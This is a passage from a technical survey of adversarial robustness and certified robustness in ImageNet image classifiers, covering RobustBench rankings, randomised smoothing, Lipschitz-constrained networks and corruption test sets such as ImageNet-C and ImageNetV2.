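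Tests with AutoAttack have since confirmed that the robustness is real. In the results that Croce and colleagues distribute with their software, Wong and colleagues' ResNet-50 scores 26.2% at 4/255, three points below the ResNet-50 from the Robustness library. The clean accuracy of Wong and colleagues' network is 55.6%, about seven points below the library network's, so training with less computation also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs.

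### Better training and larger networks

Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) trained several robust networks for *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, a study of how well such networks adapt to new tasks. In the RobustBench results, the larger of these networks are more robust. The ResNet-18 scores 25.3%, the ResNet-50 35.0%, and a ResNet-50 with wider layers 38.1%.

Size cannot explain all the later progress, because researchers have obtained very different scores from networks of nearly the same design. The table gives three examples from RobustBench. The earlier transformers come from *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (Mo and colleagues, 2022). The later ones come from *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) and *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023).

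| Network | Earlier version | Accuracy under attack | Later version | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Robustness library, 2019 | 29.2% | Salman and colleagues, 2020 | 35.0% |
| ViT-B | Mo and colleagues, 2022 | 34.4% | Singh and colleagues, 2023 | 54.7% |
| Swin-B | Mo and colleagues, 2022 | 38.3% | Liu and colleagues, 2023 | 56.2% |

ViT-B and Swin-B are vision transformers. Swin compares patches only within small windows of the image, which shift from layer to layer, instead of comparing every patch with every other. A better training method raised Swin-B's score by 17.9 points, more than the gap between Salman and colleagues' smallest and largest networks.

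Singh and colleagues trained for up to 300 epochs (passes through the training images) and applied heavy random changes to the images. They also replaced the first layer, which cuts the image into patches, with a few small convolutions (a ConvStem). This accounts for part of the 20-point difference between the two versions of ViT-B. With the same approach, four sizes of the convolutional network ConvNeXt reached 49.5%, 52.4%, 56.1% and 57.7%. The largest has about seven times as many parameters as the smallest. Doubling the size from the third to the fourth added only 1.6 points.

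According to Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Liu and colleagues trained their transformers and ConvNeXt networks for 300 epochs with strong image variation. They used only three PGD steps per image, but with one update per image, the training still required about 1.5 billion gradient computations. Their Swin-L scored 62.3% under AutoAttack on a sample of 1,000 images, compared with 42.2% for their ResNet-101, which had shorter training. The two networks also differ in size and design, so it is unclear from this comparison which difference mattered most.

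### The ranking in 2026

Bunzel noted in July 2026 that the newest model in RobustBench dated from 2024. The table shows the top seven entries in the version that Croce and colleagues distributed in 2026, and an undefended network for comparison.

| Rank | Model | Network | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MIMIR | Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| 2 | Liu and colleagues | Swin-L | 78.92% | 59.56% |
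| 3 | MeanSparse | Swin-L | 78.80% | 58.92% |
| 4 | MixedNUTS | ConvNeXtV2-L and Swin-L | 81.48% | 58.50% |
| 5 | Liu and colleagues | ConvNeXt-L | 78.02% | 58.48% |
| 6 | MeanSparse | ConvNeXt-L | 77.92% | 58.22% |
| 7 | Singh and colleagues | ConvNeXt-L with ConvStem | 77.00% | 57.70% |
| – | Ordinary training | ResNet-50 | 76.52% | 0.00% |

MIMIR first trains its network to fill in hidden parts of images and then applies adversarial training. It leads Liu and colleagues' Swin-L by 0.12 percentage points, or six of the 5,000 images. On the 1,000-image sample that Reznik and colleagues used, Liu and colleagues' model leads instead, with 62.3% to MIMIR's 61.4%. Neither test shows which model is more robust.

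In the same comparison, Reznik and colleagues list 17 other RobustBench models, including MIMIR. All 17 scored 0.5 to 2.8 points higher on the 1,000 images than on RobustBench's 5,000. These differences can be as large as the gap between first and seventh place, so researchers should compare models only on the same images.

MeanSparse (2024) modifies a network after training. It replaces internal features that are close to their average value with that average, so that small changes to the image have less effect on later layers. The method appeared to set a record when applied to Liu and colleagues' Swin-L. Bunzel gives the resulting model's AutoAttack accuracy as 62.1% and calls it the top model.

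RobustBench lists the same model at 58.9%, in third place. The lower figure probably comes from a stronger attack, since the ranking uses the lowest accuracy that anyone has found. It makes the model slightly less robust than the original Swin-L, which MeanSparse was meant to improve. The ConvNeXt-L version also scores slightly below the original, at 58.2% against 58.5%. Replacing features with a constant gives them a gradient of zero, much as rounding does to pixels, which could explain why AutoAttack alone overestimated robustness.

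MixedNUTS combines the outputs of a robust classifier and an ordinary one. Compared with Liu and colleagues' Swin-L alone, its accuracy is 2.6 points higher on clean images and 1.1 points lower under attack.

RobustBench does not list the highest scores. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) adversarially trained a very large transformer on about a billion web images. It reports about 71% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of size 4/255, which is 11.4 points above the previous record. More training data thus raised robust accuracy more than any change to the network since 2023.

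Researchers have since used similar training for vision-language models such as OpenCLIP, which match pictures to written descriptions. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) trained one such model on attacked images from the start, instead of adding robustness later. The model was about 20 points more robust on ImageNet than earlier models of its kind.

### The loss of clean accuracy

Papers on adversarial training usually report a model's clean accuracy without giving an ordinary network's accuracy for comparison. For *VanillaBench*, Bunzel calculated the difference in clean accuracy between ordinary networks and all 30 defended ImageNet models in RobustBench. The defended models average 73.1% accuracy on clean images and 46.7% under attack. The table compares their average clean accuracy with that of several kinds of ordinary model.

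| Compared with | Accuracy of ordinary model | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| Same or similar network, ordinary training | 83.1% (median) | −8.5 points |
| Median of published models | 82.6% | −9.5 points |
| Best published model | 91.0% | −17.9 points |

The first row comes closest to isolating the effect of adversarial training. The differences range from a loss of 20.5 points to a gain of 0.4. Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from software libraries and the papers that introduced the networks, so the two versions of a network may also differ in other parts of their training or in how researchers prepared the images.

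The 17.9-point gap in the last row overstates how much clean accuracy is lost by making models robust, because the models were trained on different amounts of data. CoCa, the best published model in Bunzel's comparison, was trained on billions of images, whereas 29 of the 30 defended models used no extra data. ViT-5 has the best clean result from ImageNet images alone, at 86.0%. The ten most robust models average 77.9%, which is 13.1 points below CoCa but only about eight below ViT-5.

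The loss of clean accuracy has shrunk as training has improved. Bunzel gives a mean clean accuracy of 60.3% for the defended models of 2020, 72.6% for 2022 and 77.4% for 2024. Accuracy under attack also rose over those years. The best defended models now classify clean photographs more accurately than an ordinary ResNet-50, though an ordinary network of their own size would do better.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. Salman and colleagues' ResNet-50 scores 64.0% on clean images and 35.0% under attack, while an ordinary ResNet-50 scores 76.5% and 0%. If an attacker alters a share $q$ of the images, the defended network is more accurate overall when

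$$64.0(1-q) + 35.0\,q > 76.5(1-q)$$

which requires $q$ to be above about 26%. This counts every error equally. Someone who runs a filter for banned images may care far more about the errors that an attacker can choose, and would accept the defended network at a much lower rate of attack.

### Robust models and human categories

Many small changes that people ignore also leave an adversarially trained network's output unchanged, so the network might divide images into classes much as people do. Earlier studies gave this idea some support by finding that images designed to alter a robust network's output tend to affect human perception too. Reznik and colleagues tested it with images on which robust models disagree.

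They started from four robust networks trained by Liu and colleagues: ResNet-101, ViT-B, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L. For each pair of networks, they picked two classes from a list of eight, such as "lion" and "race car". They then searched for an input to BigGAN, an image generator, that produced an image one network confidently classified as a lion and the other as a race car. The search used no gradients, so misleading gradients could not affect it. Three images for each combination of the six network pairs and 56 ordered class pairs gave 1,008 images.

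Sixty people each judged 168 of these images, and ten people saw each image. They chose between the two classes and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. On the images designed for a given network, people agreed with that network 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, depending on the network. A person's choice matched the majority choice of the other participants 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Agreement with the networks stayed near 50% even on images that all ten people classified the same way.

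No network did clearly better than the rest. The four scores must average 50% because the two networks in a pair give opposite answers, so a person who agrees with one disagrees with the other. In a simulation where people's choices followed one of the networks, that network scored between 85.5% and 87.9% on its own images.

A second comparison avoids this constraint by using models that played no part in creating the images. Reznik and colleagues tested the 17 other RobustBench models on all 1,008 images. On average, these models agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The highest rate for any of these models was 73.2%. Models with higher accuracy under attack did not agree with people more often.

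The 14-point gap is good evidence that robust models separate classes differently from how people do, at least on unusual computer-generated images from eight classes. The study included no ordinary networks for comparison, so it does not show that adversarial training made the models less like people. The gap also does not contradict the RobustBench scores, because adversarial training controls a model's answers only within a small distance of its training photographs, and most of the generated images lie far outside that range.

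### Larger changes, other norms and patches

Accuracy can fall steeply as the perturbation budget grows. The accuracy of one CIFAR-10 model that Croce and Hein tested fell from 48.0% at 4/255 to 9.9% at 8/255. Two ImageNet models with equal RobustBench scores could therefore differ widely at twice the budget.

Resistance to one norm also does not guarantee resistance to another. An ℓ2 budget of 3 allows an attacker to turn three pixels from black to white, a change of 255 levels in each of nine colour values. An ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 does not allow such a change, so a model in the ranking may never have been trained on one. The order of the models can also depend on the norm. Among networks with a ConvStem, ConvNeXt does best against the ℓ∞ changes used in training, but ViT does better against kinds of change not used in training.

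An attacker using a sticker or other patch can completely change the pixels it covers, although a patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers only 5% of a 224-by-224-pixel image. Other attackers might rotate a photograph, alter its colours or take a new one from an odd angle. Croce and colleagues describe resistance to small ℓ∞ and ℓ2 changes as necessary but not sufficient, and warn that a good score doesn't make a model safe to use. They suggested future rankings for patches and unfamiliar kinds of change, but in 2026 the ImageNet results in their software still covered only ℓ∞ changes and common image corruptions such as blur and fog.

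AutoAttack has full access to the model, so the ranking is stricter than necessary for attackers who must rely on adversarial examples transferred from another network. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) tested nine transferred attacks on 181 models, using RobustBench's 5,000 ImageNet images and its perturbation limit for ImageNet.

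The attacks worked best when the attacker's network and the target were both defended or both undefended. Against undefended ImageNet models, examples built on undefended networks reduced accuracy by 25 points more than those built on defended ones. Against defended models, examples built on defended networks reduced accuracy by about 1.7 points more than those built on undefended ones. Earlier tests had built examples only on undefended networks, and so underestimated the loss of accuracy by a factor of up to 3.7.

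Fenaux and colleagues conclude that a company may gain some security by not revealing whether its model is defended. On ImageNet, this secrecy mainly protects undefended models, since an attacker gains less than two points on average from knowing that the target is defended. Such an attacker does better by preparing the attack on a defended network, which is easy to obtain because most of those on RobustBench are free to download.

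## Guaranteed robustness and certified accuracy

Attacks can show that a defence fails but cannot prove that it works, so researchers looked for classifiers whose answers provably stay the same under any change to the image within a given distance. The best-known ImageNet result is a certified top-1 accuracy of 71.1% for ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5. It relies on randomised smoothing, in which a network classifies many noisy copies of an image and the most common answer becomes the prediction.

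### Why exact verification did not reach ImageNet

An exact verification method determines whether any change to an image within a given radius alters a network's answer. Many networks consist of units that pass on a positive input and replace a negative one with zero. If each unit is fixed as either on or off, the network is linear and easy to check. But $n$ units have up to $2^n$ combinations of on and off states, and the method has to rule out a change that alters the answer in all of them.

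*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports that exact methods can handle networks with at most about 100,000 activations (the numbers that a network's units output), and only if the networks are trained in a way that restricts what they can learn. The first layer of a ResNet-50 alone outputs 112 × 112 × 64 = 802,816 numbers.

Conservative methods are faster because they may fail to certify an image that is robust. Some of them calculate, layer by layer, a range that contains every value the permitted changes could produce. These ranges tend to become too wide. For example, suppose a layer subtracts one number from another, and the two are always equal and between 0 and 1. The true difference is always 0, but the calculated range is −1 to 1. Over dozens of layers, such errors build up until the method can certify nothing. Training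 can keep the ranges narrow, but in one case it did so by driving many of the network's weights to zero. As of 2019, no method of this kind had worked on a network that could classify ImageNet.

### How randomised smoothing works

Randomised smoothing treats the network as a black box. It adds Gaussian noise to the image, which means shifting every colour value by a separate random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If $f$ is the network, the smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that $f$ gives most often:

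$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common class and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that $g$ gives the same answer for every change with an ℓ2 norm below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share $p$ of the area under the curve to its left. If σ = 0.5, $p_A$ = 0.9 and $p_B$ = 0.1, then $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)$ is −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

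The proof is based on the worst case among all networks that give class A to 90% of the noisy copies. The worst-case network has a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's change, 1.28 standard deviations from the image, which is a distance of 0.64 because σ is 0.5. A change of 0.3 towards the boundary lowers the share of copies in class A from 90% to about 75%, and a change of 0.64 lowers it to 50%, where the classes tie. Changes of the same size lower the share by no more than this for any other network that starts at 90%.

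The formula therefore can't be improved without knowing more about the network, but for a particular network the true radius may be much larger than the certified one. Cohen and colleagues constructed an example in which the smoothed classifier gives the same answer everywhere, yet the formula certifies a radius arbitrarily close to zero.

On a 224 by 224 image, an attacker limited to a radius of 0.64 can change one colour value by 163 of 255 levels, 100 values by about 16 levels each, or all 150,528 values by 0.4 of a level each. The noise is far larger, with a standard deviation of 127 levels per value and an ℓ2 norm of about 194.

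The same radius is easier to certify on a larger image. Averaging each two-by-two block of pixels halves the noise, so a classifier for images twice as wide and high can tolerate twice as much noise. This doubles its certified radius.

### From formula to certificate

Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. They classify 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most common class as the candidate.
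2. They classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many fall in that class.
3. From the count they calculate a lower bound on $p_A$ that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. They assume the worst case, in which all the remaining probability belongs to one rival, so that $p_B = 1 - p_A$ and $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. If the lower bound is not above one half, they certify nothing.

For example, if the classifier assigns 90,300 of the 100,000 copies to the candidate class, the lower bound is about 0.900, which gives the radius of 0.64 calculated above.

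The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if the classifier gives all 100,000 copies the same label, the lower bound on $p_A$ stays slightly below 1, so the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ. With 10,000 copies, the limit is about 3.2σ.

An ordinary network is inaccurate on images with this much noise, so Cohen and colleagues trained a separate ResNet-50 on noisy images for each noise level. The table gives certified top-1 accuracy by radius. At radius 0, this is the smoothed classifier's accuracy on clean images.

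| Noise σ | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% |

More noise allows larger radii but destroys more of the image. An ordinary ResNet-50 scores about 76% on clean images, so even the lowest noise level reduces accuracy by nine points. The zeros come from the limit on the radius, which is about 0.95 at σ = 0.25 for any network.

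These figures come from every hundredth validation image, 500 in total. Certifying an image took 110 seconds, so the whole validation set would have taken about 64 days on the same hardware. With a sample of this size, the 95% confidence interval for the 49% is about ±4.4 points. PixelDP, an earlier form of smoothing with a looser proof, had certified 16% at the same radius, so the improvement is far too large to be chance.

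Classifying an image without certifying it is much faster. With 100 copies, each answer took 0.15 seconds. The classifier was right on 65% of images and gave no answer on 12%, because no class had a clear enough lead. With 10,000 copies, each answer took 15 seconds, and the classifier was right on 69% of images and gave no answer on 1%.

### Certified top-5 accuracy

Jia and colleagues extended the proof to a model's top $k$ classes. Their smoothed classifier returns the $k$ classes that the network assigns most often to noisy copies of an image. The proof guarantees that the correct label $l$ stays among them for every change to the image smaller than a radius $R_l$, though its rank may change.

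To push the label out of the top five, an attacker has to lift five classes above it. These classes share a limited amount of probability, and the new bound makes use of this. Let $S_t$ be the $t$ weakest of the label's $k$ strongest rivals, and $p_{S_t}$ their combined probability. The radius is the solution of

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_l) - \frac{R_l}{\sigma}\Big) = \min_{1 \le t \le k} \frac{1}{t}\,\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_{S_t}) + \frac{R_l}{\sigma}\Big)$$

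The left side is the lowest probability the label could have after a change of size $R_l$. The right side is an upper bound on the probability to which the attacker can raise the weakest of the rivals. For $k = 1$, the equation reduces to Cohen and colleagues' formula. For larger $k$ it has no simple solution, so Jia and colleagues solve it by repeatedly halving an interval that contains the answer.

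Suppose a photograph is labeled "German shepherd", and with σ = 0.5 the network classifies 45% of the noisy copies as "malinois" and 40% as "German shepherd". The next four classes get 5%, 4%, 3% and 2%. The label is in second place, so it has no top-1 certificate. To push it out of the top five, an attacker would have to raise at least four of the weaker classes above it. The strongest four total 14%. A change of 0.48 could raise that total to at most 45%, an average of about 11% each, and could lower the label to about 11% as well. The label is therefore guaranteed to stay in the top five for any change smaller than about 0.48.

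Jia and colleagues used the ResNet-50 that Cohen and colleagues had trained with σ = 0.5. These are the certified accuracies for changes smaller than 0.5:

| Measure | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| Top-1 | 46.6% |
| Top-3 | 57.8% |
| Top-5 | 62.8% |

Top-5 accuracy is 16.2 points higher than top-1. On ImageNet, the gap stayed about the same as the radius grew.

### Removing the noise before classifying

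Training a classifier on noisy images lowers its accuracy on clean ones, and it means an existing classifier can't be used unchanged. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) instead placed a second network in front of an ordinary classifier to remove the noise. The guarantee still holds because the proof makes no assumptions about $f$, so $f$ can be the two networks combined. But its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 33%, well below Cohen and colleagues' 49%.

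Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the specially trained denoiser with a diffusion model. Diffusion models generate images by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step, so they have already learned to denoise images at many noise levels. The team found the step that corresponds to noise of size σ, ran the model once from there, and passed the result to BEiT, a vision transformer with 88.6% clean accuracy, without needing to train either network further.

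The table compares certified top-1 accuracies. The third row gives the best earlier result at each radius, from methods that train the classifier for smoothing.

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| *Denoised Smoothing* | 33% | 14% | 6% | – | – |
| Best earlier result | 57.0% | 44.6% | 39.8% | 30.4% | 23.4% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

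The diffusion model helps most at small radii. Carlini and colleagues describe their method as the best for radii up to 2, but in their own results it is slightly behind at 1.5 and 2.0. They tested 1,000 images, so those two differences are within sampling error, though the loss at 3.0 is outside it.

They suspect that the diffusion model invents content when an image is very noisy, and that this content includes signs of a wrong class. The number of copies may also matter. They used 10,000 per image, so with σ = 1, a radius of 3.0 requires at least 9,997 matching answers. With the 100,000 copies that Cohen and colleagues used, about 99,900 would be enough, so the network could be wrong about three times as often.

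A row in this table also combines results from more than one classifier. Carlini and colleagues chose the best of three noise levels for each radius. The version with 71.1% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 has 82.8% clean accuracy and certifies nothing at 1.0, while the version with 29.5% certified accuracy at 2.0 has 60.0% clean accuracy.

Some of the gain may come from BEiT, which was trained on more images than ImageNet-1k contains. On CIFAR-10, the team compared a classifier pretrained on a larger dataset with one trained only on CIFAR-10. At radius 0.5, certified accuracy was 63.0% for the first and 55.7% for the second. A little extra training on denoised images raised the second to 63.8%, so more data was not essential there. The team did not repeat this comparison on ImageNet.

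Running the diffusion model for all its steps gives sharper images than a single step but worse classification. Each step adds a little fresh noise, which destroys information about the original, and the model fills the gaps with plausible details that may belong to another class. A single step leaves a blurry image that usually still shows the right object. *DensePure* (2022) tried to improve the multi-step process by running it several times on each noisy copy and taking a majority vote. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), which also tested multi-step denoising on ImageNet, found that the extra steps made answers more variable and lowered clean accuracy.

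*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) keeps the single denoising step and adapts the classifier to the blurry images it produces, by training on noise chosen to make the denoised images especially hard to classify. The paper reports gains over Carlini and colleagues' method, but certified only 100 ImageNet images. With that many images, an accuracy of 70% has a 95% confidence interval of about ±9 points, which is too wide to confirm a modest improvement.

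### Guarantees without sampling

Smoothing usually takes 10,000 to 100,000 network passes per image. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder et al., 2026) reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing with nearly a tenth of the computation and no training on noise. The method treats most of the network as linear near the image and calculates from this how noise would affect the output. Its confidence bound covers error from the random sampling that remains, but not the difference between the approximation and the real network. A linear approximation is most accurate for small changes, but noise with σ = 0.25 moves a 224 by 224 image by an ℓ2 distance of about 97. The certificates are therefore weaker evidence of robustness than those from standard smoothing.

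Another approach builds the guarantee into the network by limiting its Lipschitz constant, the most that its output can change per unit of change in the input. Suppose a two-class network has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and outputs a positive number for one class and a negative number for the other. If the output is 0.8, no change to the input with an ℓ2 norm below 0.8 can change the predicted class. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) explains that such a certificate takes only one pass through the network.

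The Lipschitz constants of successive layers multiply. Fifty layers with a constant of 1.1 each give a bound of 117 for the whole network, which makes the certified radius 117 times smaller than with a constant of 1. Designers therefore use layers that rotate their input without stretching it, but training these has taken a lot of computation, and most such networks have stayed small.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) found a faster way to train rotation layers and replaced convolutions with shifts of the image, which, like rotations, preserve distances. These changes allowed them to train a network with two billion parameters. They trained separate versions for two radii.

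| Network | Parameters | Clean, version for radius 1 | Certified at 1 | Clean, version for radius 0.14 | Certified at 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 18.8% | 14.2% | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| BRONet, with generated training images | 86 million | – | – | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 41.0% | 22.4% | 57.0% | 41.2% |

At the smaller radius, LipNeXt leads BRONet by only half a percentage point, though LipNeXt used no generated images. At radius 1, its certified accuracy is 22.4%, compared with 37% for Cohen and colleagues and 54.3% for Carlini and colleagues. Guarantees that don't rely on sampling still greatly reduce accuracy, but larger networks are shrinking that loss.

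### Certified accuracy and the ℓ∞ rankings

Carlini and colleagues' 71.1% and the 59.7% at the top of RobustBench don't show which classifier is more robust, because they were measured under different limits on changes to the image. RobustBench uses an ℓ∞ budget, which rules out large changes to any single value but allows ℓ2 distances of about 6.1, twelve times the radius of 0.5 used for the 71.1%.

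An ℓ2 certificate with a radius of 6.1 would also cover the whole ℓ∞ budget, but the largest radius in the tables above is half that, and accuracy at that radius is already low. With Gaussian noise, the proof covers exactly an ℓ2 ball of changes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that smoothing with other kinds of noise can certify other norms.

A smoothing certificate also has a small chance of being wrong, at most 0.1% per image in Cohen and colleagues' tests. Hu and colleagues consider this risk unacceptable where security is critical, and add that lowering it takes many more samples. The effect on test scores is small. Applying Cohen and colleagues' correction for false certificates lowers their 49% to about 48%. Lowering the risk also doesn't always require more samples. In the example with 90,300 matching copies, cutting it to one in a million shrinks the radius only from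 0.641 to 0.637.

The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network used alone. In practice, the smoothed classifier's output is estimated from a limited number of noisy copies of the image. An attacker may use a change just under the certified radius to bring two classes so close together that the classifier often declines to answer. RobustBench excludes models with random steps, so a smoothed classifier could not enter its ranking.

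Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. Cohen and colleagues' classifier has 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 and 67% clean accuracy, so its true robust accuracy at that radius is between 49% and 67%. If two models are tested on the same images with the same norm and budget, and one has 50% certified accuracy while the other has 50% accuracy under attack, the certified model is at least as robust as the other. If its certified accuracy were 40%, either model could be more robust.

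## Corrupted and unfamiliar images as tests of robustness

Attacks and certificates concern small changes to a photograph, but classifiers in everyday use also encounter fog, camera shake, drawings, and objects in unusual positions, such as a chair lying on its side. Since 2019, researchers have built test sets of such images using ImageNet's classes, so existing classifiers can be tested without retraining. Training on hundreds of millions of varied images from the web has helped on nearly all of these sets, while training a classifier to resist attacks has helped on only some.

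### Fifteen corruptions at five strengths

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which consists of the 50,000 validation images damaged by software in 15 ways.

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise (as in low light), shot noise, impulse noise |
| Blur | out of focus, frosted glass, camera motion, zoom |
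| Weather | snow, frost on the lens, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each corruption comes in five strengths, so there are 75 damaged copies of the validation set, or 3.75 million images. The software varies the damage between images where possible, for example by generating a new fog pattern for each photograph. It saves the results as lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with added noise also has slight compression damage.

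The test is meant to measure how well a model handles types of corruption it was not trained on. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore discourage training on the 15 corruptions, and they supply four others (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for choosing settings during development.

Some corruptions are much harder than others, so the standard score compares each error with AlexNet's. Let $E_{s,c}^f$ be the top-1 error of model $f$ on corruption $c$ at strength $s$. The corruption error is

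$$\text{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

and the mean corruption error (mCE) is its average over the 15 corruptions. On Gaussian noise, AlexNet's error averages 88.6% over the five strengths and ResNet-50's about 70.9%, so ResNet-50 has a corruption error of 70.9/88.6, or 80%. Its other values run from 57% for brightness to 89% for frosted glass, and the mean of all 15 is 76.7%.

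ResNet-50, which has an mCE of 76.7%, gets about 61% of ImageNet-C images wrong, compared with 23.9% of clean images. The 61% comes from multiplying each corruption error by AlexNet's error on that corruption and averaging the results. An mCE can exceed 100%, as it does for SqueezeNet, a very small network whose mCE of 104.4% makes it slightly worse than AlexNet. Some papers don't use AlexNet as a baseline. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024), for example, reports plain accuracy averaged over all 19 corruptions, which can't be compared directly with an mCE.

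A model can lower its mCE simply by being more accurate on all images. To separate the two effects, Hendrycks and Dietterich also subtract the clean error:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s}\big(E_{s,c}^f - E_{\text{clean}}^f\big)}{\sum_{s}\big(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\big)}$$

Gaussian noise raises ResNet-50's error by 47.0 points, from 23.9% to 70.9%, and AlexNet's by 45.1 points, from 43.5% to 88.6%. The ratio of the two increases is 104%, and the average ratio over all corruptions is 105%. By this measure, ResNet-50 was no more robust than AlexNet, and nearly all its advantage on corrupted images came from its higher accuracy on clean ones. The comparison is slightly unfair to ResNet-50 because AlexNet has less accuracy to lose. Even so, larger networks did better, and ResNeXt-101's average ratio was 80.1%.

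Training a ResNet-50 on the original photographs plus copies repainted in the style of artworks lowered its mean corruption error (mCE) from 76.7% to 69.3%. Filtering noise from the images before classification instead raised the mCE to 82.1%, probably because the filter also removed fine detail from images without noise.

The same paper introduced ImageNet-P, a set of short image sequences in which each frame differs slightly from the previous one or from the original. The score is based on how often a model changes its answer. When the photograph changed slightly in size from frame to frame, a ResNet-18 switched its top answer 15.6% of the time. A related measure tracks how much the order of the top five answers changes. Attackers had already broken the defence called adversarial logit pairing, but it still cut the rate of switching by 41% on a small version of the test.

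### A second validation set

Unlike ImageNet-C, which reuses old photographs, the ImageNetV2 test set contains 10,000 new ones, ten per class. Recht and colleagues collected them to find out whether ten years of work on the same validation images had inflated the scores. They took the photographs from Flickr, considered only uploads from about the same period as the originals, and gave crowd workers the original instructions.

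They also tried to match the difficulty of the original images, which they measured by selection frequency, the share of workers who pick an image when asked for examples of its class. They mixed original validation images into the workers' grids and estimated the distribution of selection frequencies for each class. For example, if 40% of the original "goldfish" images had a frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, they drew four of the ten new goldfish images from that range. Finally, they checked the new set by hand and removed images with wrong labels.

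All the models scored lower on the new set.

| Model | Original top-1 | ImageNetV2 top-1 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| Fisher vectors (before deep networks) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |

The average drop was 11.8 points in top-1 accuracy and 8.2 in top-5. Sampling error on 10,000 images is at most about one point, so chance cannot explain drops this large.

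Overfitting to the validation set should have left a particular pattern. The newest models came after the most rounds of tuning on those images, so they should have lost the most on new ones. In fact the scores lay close to a straight line:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{original accuracy} - 20.2$$

A gain of one point on the old images corresponded to a gain of 1.11 points on the new ones, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. PNASNet fell from first place to third and NASNet rose from fourth to first, but their rounded scores on the new images were the same. These results are good evidence that a decade of progress on the validation set was real. As Recht and colleagues point out, they do not rule out overfitting that raised every model's score by the same amount.

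### Why accuracy fell

Recht and colleagues favour the explanation that the new images are slightly harder. They built two more test sets from the same pool of photographs, choosing images that more of the workers had selected.

| How they chose the images | Mean selection frequency | Change in top-1 | Change in top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original set | 0.73 | −11.8 | −8.2 |
| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 | −1.2 |
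| Highest frequency in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 | +1.8 |

Average accuracy varied by 14 points depending on the choice of images, about as much as it varied among the convolutional networks that followed AlexNet. But the matched set had a selection frequency of 0.73, compared with 0.71 for the original images, so by this measure it should have been slightly easier.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, argued that the matching itself was flawed. They compared it to flipping every coin in two piles ten times, where one pile holds fair coins and the other holds coins that always land heads. The few fair coins that come up heads every time have the same record as the trick coins, but about half of their next ten flips should be tails.

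Votes on photographs have the same problem. With only about ten votes per image, some photographs get a high frequency by luck. Lucky scores are more common among raw search results, most of which are poor, than among ImageNet images, which had already passed one vote. In a simple version of the argument, the new set is a blend of two distributions:

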